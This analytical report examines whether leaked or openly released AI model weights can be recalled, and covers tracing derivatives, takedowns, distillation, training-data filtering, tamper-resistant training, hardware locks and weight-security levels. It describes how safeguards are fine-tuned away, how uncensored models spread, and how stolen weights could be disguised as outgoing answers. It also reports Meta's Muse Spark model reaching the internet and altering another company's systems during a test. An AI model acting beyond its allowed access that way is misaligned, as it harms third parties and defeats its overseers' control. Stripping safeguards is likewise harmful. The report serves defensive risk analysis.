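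Attackers are unlikely to run short of flaws soon. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in one monthly release, a record, and attackers were already exploiting at least one of them (Zorz, 2026, *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)*). Each of those fixes is worth installing, but no single fix could stop a model the way the March 2017 update stopped EternalBlue on the computers that installed it.

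In other respects, the comparison overstates the danger of models. EternalBlue was ready to use when it leaked, and criminals built a worldwide attack around it within 28 days. Someone who downloads a model still has to find the computing power to run it, get useful work out of it and pick a target, and any of these steps may take time or fail. Defenders can also use the same model to find flaws in their own software and fix them before they are exploited. This helps only if people install the fixes, which was the weakest part of the response to EternalBlue.

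Defenders would also know less about what to repair. Microsoft could spend the weeks before the leak working on one flaw because it knew exactly where the flaw was. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its published model may know only that the model is good at attacking a certain type of control system. The owners of those systems could use the lead time to install overdue updates and disconnect any systems they cannot update, but they would not know which flaw an attacker will try.

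## Why copies of model weights cannot all be removed

The responses to the OPM, DigiNotar and EternalBlue incidents reduced harm without deleting the stolen files. Deleting every copy of a dangerous model would be better, if anyone could do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes open-weight releases as irreversible because nobody can recall the weights. Leaked or stolen weights cannot be recalled either once they have spread, but a theft might be reversible if only one thief has the file and has had it for a few hours. Whether every copy can be removed depends on the conditions that let the clinics repair their computers: a list of the affected systems, authority over them, a trusted copy to restore, and a way to verify the result.

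### The update OpenAI withdrew and the model it could not

Outside evaluators found that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 also encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update by restoring the previous version. Users didn't have to do anything, because their next message went to the restored version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights can be downloaded.

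| What a recovery needs | GPT-4o update | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A list of copies | The servers that ran the service | Nobody has one |
| Authority over them | OpenAI controlled the service | Each downloader controls their own copy |
| A trusted copy | The previous version | OpenAI could publish a safer version, but nobody has to use it |
| Verification | OpenAI could check which version it was running | Nobody can inspect every private machine |

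OpenAI has plenty of trusted copies of its own models, but restoring a known-good state helps only if it replaces the bad one, as it did on the clinics' computers. If OpenAI released a safer version of gpt-oss-120b, every old copy would still work.

The comparison is a little unfair to open release, since OpenAI has not had to withdraw gpt-oss-120b. The rollback was also an incomplete recovery, because it could not undo the answers people had received from the flattering version in the days before.

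### Counting the copies

The clinics' team had a fixed set of computers to search. For published weights, a developer may have only a download count, such as three million a month for gpt-oss-120b. The number of people or companies holding copies can't be worked out from that count, because a company's servers may download the same model every time they restart, and one person may download the file once and pass it to a thousand colleagues. Hugging Face can record a download, but it can't tell whether or where the file still exists a month later.

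Responders could look for the file by its cryptographic hash. A hosting platform can do this with little computation by comparing each upload's hash with a list of forbidden hashes. But any alteration to the file changes its hash, and people alter models all the time. For example, compressing a model from two bytes per weight to half a byte rewrites practically the whole file. The compressed model is a quarter of the size and can still do most of what the original could.

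### Tracing derivative models

The easiest way to find derivative models is to read what their makers disclose. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parent model, but this is optional and nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing models, counts 2.9 million model repositories (project pages with files) on the site in July 2026. It cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there had no documented parent.

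*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) maps model ancestry from such disclosures. The researchers extracted 1,033,781 parent-child links from the labels, descriptions and names of models on Hugging Face. They tested their method on a sample of 417 repositories, using GPT-5's reading of the same public pages as the answer key. About 94% of the links the method found were correct, and it found about 94% of the links it should have, but it recognised only 69% of the models that had no parent to find. Because the answer key came from the same pages, the test measures how well the method recovers disclosed ancestry. If someone hides a model's origin, neither the method nor the answer key would reveal it.

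Investigators can look for undisclosed derivatives by comparing the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a model and its derivative remain much more alike than two models trained separately. A fingerprint is a compact summary of such numerical features. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that show signals surviving fine-tuning, merging, compression or the removal of some weights, and in some cases deliberate attempts at disguise. Its own method can also use fingerprints alone to estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. In September 2024, amateurs compared the weights of Reflection-70B by hand and showed that its maker's claims of a breakthrough did not hold up.

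A watermark is a mark the developer deliberately adds. Some watermarks make the model favour certain words as it writes, but a user can turn these off if they depend on the program that runs the model. Others are in the weights, either as an odd response to a secret prompt or as a faint pattern in the numbers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a trade-off between making these marks robust and making them hard to notice. How well they survive fine-tuning is still a research question, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It concludes that people can circumvent methods for identifying models, but that these methods are often still informative.

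Sometimes investigators can only send prompts to a suspect model through a commercial service and measure how similar its answers are to those of a known model. As *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out, this similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. An existing method can infer the order, but it needs the weights of both models.

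A false match could lead a platform to delete an innocent developer's work, and *modelDNA* treats this error as worse than a missed match. The methods could still help a response team by showing that a popular chatbot descends from the dangerous model under another name, or by giving a platform grounds to remove it. But every method needs a suspect model that somebody can examine, so none can reveal a copy on a private drive.

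### Who can order a deletion

A developer with a complete list of holders would still have to get them to delete their copies. Holders of an openly released model may have the right to refuse. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence whose copyright permission is irrevocable. The licence also grants rights too broad to allow later limits on use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). A court or government might have powers that OpenAI lacks, but only over people within its jurisdiction.

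The developer has a better claim if it never meant to publish the weights, as with Meta's LLaMA models. Meta announced them on February 24, 2023, and shared the weights only with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Torrents let downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

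That March, Meta sent takedown notices under US copyright law, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub about a program for downloading the weights. US law shields a website from some copyright claims if it promptly removes the material, so websites often comply without waiting for a court. This helped Meta, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A computer calculates them, and copyright normally requires a human author.

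The takedown notices removed some links and pages, but people kept sharing the torrent. Hobbyists had already compressed the smaller models enough to run them on laptops. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. LLaMA was weak by current standards, so its spread is little guide to how much harm a dangerous model would do. But it does show how briefly takedowns can be useful, even for a company with Meta's legal resources.

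### What deletion by a platform achieves

Hosting platforms can delete files from their own servers without a lawsuit, but a model may have several versions to delete. The security research firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" models, from which someone has removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original.

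One person usually makes an uncensored model and another redistributes it. Only 24% of those who made uncensored models also redistributed them. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, which other people turned into roughly 1,800 compressed versions. Hugging Face could delete all 192 originals and the compressed versions would remain.

Another account, Triangle104, had published 936 compressed versions. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that copies of these models persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

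Deletion may work better against the large redistributors. Three accounts, including Triangle104, made 52% of the compressed versions, so a platform could remove many files by acting against a few people. Removing models from convenient services may also help. Of 1,643 applications that 10a Labs linked to uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama, which lets users download a model with one command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. If Ollama removed a model, some of these developers would probably choose another one rather than look for a private copy.

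The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because 10a Labs counted repositories, several of which may contain the same weights, and used an AI model to sort them without checking its accuracy against human judgements. It also did not cover private repositories or other model-sharing sites, such as China's ModelScope. Leaving out other sites probably makes deletion look more effective than it is, because Hugging Face can delete only the files it hosts.

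### How use restrictions fade

The conditions of an open-weight licence, such as a ban on military use, are written in a text that accompanies the weights. Someone who fine-tunes the model gets its abilities automatically but has to copy the conditions by hand.

In an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories, Xu and colleagues identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants over up to ten steps. Each step is one derivation, such as a fine-tune or a merge. The share of descendants with visible evidence of a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, the share would fall from 100% to 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

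Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could work out a model's status from public evidence. After one step, an outsider could do so 38% of the time. The share then rose and fell before dropping to 9% at the seventh step. They call this depth the "governance horizon", the point at which at least 80% of descendants lack enough evidence for a decision.

Other researchers have found similar losses. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), which maps 880,057 models, reports that half the models derived directly from Google's Gemma family had lost their licence information. Licence information can also appear without an apparent source. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined 232,270 chains leading from a training dataset through a model to an application. In 91,067 of them, an unknown licence at an earlier stage became a definite one later.

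Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to how people reuse models, not to openness alone. They compared the models with Python software packages, starting from packages under a strict licence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average licence strictness fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps, then roughly levelled off. A software package normally includes a machine-readable list of the packages it depends on, but a derivative model may carry no such record of its parent.

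They also simulated remedies. In one, the platform automatically copied a parent's restrictions to a model whose licence was missing. This left the seven-step horizon unchanged unless the platform applied it to more than half of those models, because many had no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive default for models of unknown origin, worked better. At 75% enforcement, the average horizon rose to about 20 steps, although individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

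This covers only what the public can see. A legal obligation may continue after people stop mentioning it, and mentioning it may not make it enforceable. Missing records would still slow down a developer trying to contact thousands of uploaders and prove that its terms applied to each of them, but better records wouldn't stop someone who had decided to ignore the licence.

### Removing 99% of the copies

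Even a very successful removal campaign would probably leave some copies. If 1,000 people each hold a copy, and responders remove each one with a probability of 0.99, the expected number of survivors is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. If the removals are independent, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. The result depends heavily on the number of copies:

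| Copies at the start | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

Responders would have an even chance of removing all 1,000 copies only if their failure rate were about 7 in 10,000 or lower. No takedown campaign is likely to be that reliable against people who want to keep the file.

Real removals are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of removing every copy. If all 1,000 copies are on one company's servers, and the company has a 99% chance of deleting everything, the chance that no copy survives is also 99%. If instead 990 holders always comply and ten never do, that chance is zero. The expected number of survivors is 10 in both cases, so an average removal rate is of very little use in judging whether eradication is possible.

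The second case is closer to what would happen with a dangerous model. Companies and universities would mostly comply with an order to delete it, while someone planning an attack would have the strongest reason to hide a copy. Deleting 99% of the copies could therefore reduce the danger by much less than 99%.

People can also duplicate any copies that remain. A copy of a file works as well as the original, and making one costs almost nothing. If the number of copies doubled every week, ten remaining copies would become more than 1,000 in seven weeks, and a single copy would do so in ten. If responders missed any copies, they would have to keep removing new ones indefinitely.

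Whether every copy could eventually be removed depends on whether copying or removal happens faster. In a simple model, each copy is eventually either deleted or duplicated. If the chances are 40% and 60%, the probability *s* that a copy and all its descendants eventually disappear is given by *s* = 0.4 + 0.6*s*², because the copy is either deleted or becomes two copies whose lines must both die out. The relevant solution is the smaller one, two-thirds. Three copies then have about a 30% chance of all dying out, and 1,000 copies have practically none. If deletion is more likely than duplication, every line dies out eventually. But this assumes that every copy is exposed to deletion, which is not true of a copy on a disconnected drive.

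That drive is also why nobody can verify that the work is finished. Suppose responders think there is a 90% chance that at least one copy survives, and their search would find a surviving copy 20% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls only to about 88%. The clinics could inspect every machine on their list, so finding nothing was much stronger evidence that they had finished.

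### When one thief has the only copy

The chance of removing every copy is much higher in the first hours after a theft. If there is one copy and the police know who has it, they may be able to seize it. A 99% chance of removing that copy is then a 99% chance of removing them all, provided that it really is the only one.

In a hypothetical case, an employee copies a 200-gigabyte file of weights to a laptop at 2 p.m., the developer's monitoring software raises an alert, and the police have the laptop by 5 p.m. Uploading the whole file at 100 megabits a second would take about four and a half hours, so the employee could not have finished at that speed. But compressing the model to a quarter of its size would cut the upload to little more than an hour, and copying the original to a fast portable drive might take less than four minutes.

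Investigators would therefore need several kinds of evidence that the copy had not spread:

- Network records from a source the thief could not alter, showing that less data left the laptop than the smallest useful version of the model would require.
- A forensic examination of the laptop that shows no connection to another drive and no sign that anyone erased the logs.
- An account of where the laptop was, and who could use it, from the theft to the seizure.
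- Evidence that the file was encrypted (unreadable without a key) and that the thief never had the key. This would be the best evidence of all, because any further copies would then be unreadable too.

Finding no copies on public forums would not show that all copies are gone, since a thief may keep the model secret. The other evidence weakens each day, because investigators have to account for more time and more devices.

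Bargaining is less reliable than seizure. A thief can promise to delete a file, or hand over a laptop, and keep another copy. When the UK's National Crime Agency took over the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, it found that they still held data belonging to victims who had paid a ransom. Bargaining is more promising with someone who has a lot to lose, such as an identified employee who might surrender every device and account in return for a lighter sentence. A business partner that received the weights by mistake usually has no reason to keep them. Neither seizure nor bargaining is likely to work with a foreign intelligence service, which would have backups and be beyond the reach of the police.

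The exception covers leaks as well as thefts. Meta might have contained the LLaMA leak if it had found the person responsible before the link went up on 4chan, but within a week of the model's announcement it was too late to do so.

### Spreading a capability without the file

A capability can also spread without anyone copying the weights, through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company sends the teacher many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because they show the student how to work through a problem. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

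On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of requests since at least late 2024, sharing subscriptions among teams and buying access through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also say Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

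MiniMax switched its distillation campaign to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). All six companies have published open-weight models, so a capability that first appeared in a closed American model could end up in a file that anyone can download.

The advisory is stronger evidence that distillation happened than of how much it contributed. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, but a list of teacher models does not show how good the students would have been without them. The advisory also says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither teacher was publicly available until later in 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. SecureWorld adds that the agencies infer that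 the Chinese government knew about the work but present no direct evidence that it directed it.

US officials had made similar accusations in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip away guardrails. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each new generation of American models they distil. That seems right as far as removal is concerned, because withdrawing the original model does not remove what a distilled model has already learned from it.

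A student model distilled from a teacher has its own weights, so searching for the teacher's hash would not find it, and comparing the two sets of weights may not show any relationship. Distillation is still a worse way to acquire a capability than stealing the weights. The student's developer needs a decent starting model and the computing power to train it, and the student learns only from the answers the developer collected. A thief who takes the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities that nobody has thought to test yet.

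The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. These measures depend on the developer running the model and seeing the requests. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot could have downloaded it and collected as many answers as it liked on its own computers, where OpenAI could not have closed an account or altered the answers.

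## What has to be done before weights get out

While a developer holds the only copies of a model's weights, it can still retrain the model, lock the file or decide not to publish it. Most organisations can make up for poor preparation later, as the clinics did when they fixed the flaw in their remote-access device after the attacker had used it. A developer loses some time if it discovers a dangerous capability the day before an open release, but if it discovers the capability the day after, it has only two options left, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It can stop further downloads, which slows the model's spread, and publish a safer replacement.

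Different precautions suit different ways that weights get out. Safeguards built into a model are part of every copy, whether published or stolen. Computer security protects only against leaks and theft, and releasing a model in stages helps only a developer that plans to publish it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before that stage begins. Anyone who later wants the model to know the subject has to teach it, which should take more work than undoing a refusal.

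*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text with most documents related to biological threats removed. Another AI model drew up the filter's list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents from the last part of the training text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

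The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right, so O'Brien and colleagues left out the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. In a harder version of the test, which did not show the options together, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

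The researchers tested whether the ignorance would last by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and used about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects.

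That is a large improvement on a low starting point. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. The need for such text would hinder an amateur much more than a state weapons programme, which may already have suitable documents.

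Filtering is much weaker when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

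O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because finding and understanding the right document can take most of the effort. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of models, though the paper's authors knew of no direct test on large ones. If it is, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would still be a worse research assistant in that field.

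It is also unclear how well the results carry over to leading models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best on a whole field of science and less well on tendencies such as writing abusive text, which take no specialised knowledge. Filtering out hacking knowledge is particularly awkward because a model that cannot recognise a flaw in a water company's control system cannot help the company fix it.

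The two precautions that the UK AI Security Institute still considers most important for open-weight models are careful selection of training data and an audit in which the testers can modify the model as an attacker would. The institute helped run the *Deep Ignorance* study, so its high opinion of data filtering is not independent support.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers more often add safeguards after pretraining. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to suppress what it knows about a subject, which researchers call unlearning. In one version of tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly imitates someone trying to fine-tune the safeguard away, and adjusts the weights so that such attempts work less well. The aim is to make tampering harder rather than impossible, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

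So far, the safeguards built into open-weight models can be undone with little further training. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

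One reason for the gap is that an inventor may try only a few attacks, while an attacker can keep changing the settings until something works. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) imitated a persistent attacker by testing nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each combination of model and tampering, they made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test had fallen by no more than 10%. Without that condition, they might have counted models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be useful.

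Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering, which raised its score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full and convincing answer to a harmful request. Hossain and colleagues measured whether models would refuse and did not test models that lacked the knowledge to answer, so their results do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

Training a finished model tends to change how it responds while leaving most of its knowledge in place, so some researchers have tried to suppress knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 steps of normal training they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as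 well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, suppression tripled the amount of medical text needed to catch up, compared with filtering alone. In the largest, with about a billion, it took 20 times as much text as with filtering alone. The trend is promising, but the largest model still needed only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text used in its pretraining. That model also became somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject to medicine, although filtering alone accounted for most of the decline.

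With filtering alone, the same model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical writing in general, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specialised questions. A model may learn a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns the difficult facts.

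*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model can lack certain information and still learn it quickly, and supports this with experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models. A developer therefore needs to attack its own model before release, even if it has filtered the training data well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found published results of pre-release hostile fine-tuning for only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

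Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups. Stephen Casper of MIT worked on *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench*, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent papers. But the finding that safeguards are easy to remove is consistent with the thousands of "uncensored" models available on Hugging Face.

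### Files and chips that need a key

Some researchers want to make model weights revocable, as DigiNotar's certificates were. If a model ran only with an authorised key or on an authorised chip, the developer could withhold the key from someone who misused it, and a stolen file would be useless without the key or chip.

The simplest way to lock a model's weights is to encrypt them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that keeps the weights encrypted and can fetch the key from a remote service, which checks whether the user has a valid licence. The format is meant for companies that want to send a closed model to selected customers. Its main limitation is that the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. A dishonest customer who controls the computer might be able to copy them then, and the copy would need no key.

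Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It is already in commercial use. In August 2025, Google offered its closed Gemini models to companies that wanted to run them in their own data centres, on chips with this feature (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The article describes the feature as protection for customers' sensitive data and does not assess how well it would keep the weights from a determined customer.

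Homomorphic encryption would be safer still, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is extremely slow. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while large open-weight models have thousands of times as many.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tried to tie models to particular chips using lighter methods. Their "soft" locks make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong chip. Their "hard" locks scramble the weights using a fingerprint of the right chip, such as exactly how long it takes to do a set of additions, so that the model does not work on other chips. The locks slow authorised users down very little. But Clifford and colleagues say that none of the locks provides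 security by itself, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and suitable access could get around them.

Other proposals build the restriction into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licences that expire, so that an authority could in effect revoke one by refusing to renew it. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip to make them hard to bypass. Its design switches the whole chip on or off, and it leaves licences for specific model weights to future work. New chips take years to design and make, and longer to replace the old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls research on such licensing "currently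 nascent".

Chips that check licences would do little to control existing weights while people could still run them on older chips. A developer that locks its weights also loses much of the benefit of open release, since users could no longer run the model independently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* predicts that hardware locks and homomorphic encryption will be useful for safety only in niche applications. Locks seem more promising for closed models on customers' premises, where the developer chooses the hardware and the customer has signed a contract.

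### Keeping thieves away from the weights

In 2024 the US research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. RAND (2024) defines each level by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
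| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good practice throughout the company, with the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Very few people with access, through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, with eight independent layers of security |

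The higher levels are much less certain than they appear in the table. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. But some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

One measure is to limit how much data a data centre can send out. Because model weights are large, this slows any attempt to steal them over the network. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 days to remove a 200-gigabyte model, or five if they first compressed it to a quarter of its size. The security team would have days to notice the theft, compared with the few hours that an ordinary office connection might allow.

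Legitimate users need outgoing data too. Ten gigabytes holds more than a billion words of English, which is plenty for a research team but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they need not get in users' way, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

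*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a data centre could compress its answers and set a lower limit on outgoing traffic. A thief might still disguise pieces of the weights as answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing answers for this and letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. Limits on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and they do little against distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

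Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual network use suggests that someone is moving weights, and the company expected to tighten the limits over time.

It is hard to establish which level developers reach. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. An expert speaking in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. Both are outside estimates, and the speaker stressed that companies do not state their level publicly. If the estimates are about right, a leading developer has a reasonable chance of keeping out a criminal gang but should not count on keeping out a major intelligence agency.

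The newsletter article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day the company launched it. Using a model this way is much less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off access. But the case shows that a developer's security depends partly on its suppliers.

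### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that intends to publish its weights can first offer the model as a closed service. Tse and colleagues observe that starting closed keeps both choices available, because an open model cannot be closed again. During the trial, the developer can watch how people use the model, improve its safeguards and cancel the release if something goes badly wrong.

The developer might run the trial in stages, starting with a few trusted testers, then selling access to the public, then letting customers fine-tune the model remotely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that a developer would usually not want to block harmful training data during remote fine-tuning, because it wants to see what people would do with the weights. The developer could also publish part of the model and keep the rest on its servers. This makes the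 model slower, since the two parts have to communicate for every fragment of text, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

OpenAI tried a form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and the full version in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But in August, two graduate students had published their own model of the same size as the full version. A developer can lose control of the timetable in this way, although GPT-2 itself was far too weak to be dangerous in the sense used here.

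Offering only closed access to a model at first can reveal problems before its weights are published, as happened with Meta's Muse Spark. Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, 2026, and planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. On August 5, Meta disclosed that an outside testing company had set up a cybersecurity test wrongly, which let version 1.1 reach the internet, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems. Meta learned of the problem while it could still change its plans for version 1.2. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the open version needs the same rigorous testing as the closed one.

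A trial without incidents is decent evidence about accidents and careless users, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because someone who plans an attack and knows that the weights will be public in three months has good reason to wait until then. To learn what such an attacker could do, the developer has to modify the model or let outside auditors do so.

### Government review before release

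The US government's voluntary safety review for new AI models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. One argument for the exclusion is that reviewing an open model's safeguards would be pointless, since anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. They can, but the developer of a closed model can often detect the attempt and close the account. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves, test what the model can then do, and advise against publication if it is too dangerous.

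Three major proposals in Congress would go further than a voluntary review, but none was law as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

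Timing matters much more when a government wants to block an open model, because it has to act before the weights are published. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a dangerous closed model at any time and expect the order to work. A US law would also have limited influence over a developer that publishes its weights from another country.

### What waiting is worth

Delaying a release leaves people without a useful model in the meantime. Economists have a standard way to weigh this against the risk of a mistake that nobody can undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the damage would be permanent and better information might arrive later. They showed that developing now gives up the chance to act on that information, a loss that is easy to overlook. This loss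 matters even to someone who cares only about the average outcome. Under their approach, people can still make irreversible decisions, but they should take this loss into account.

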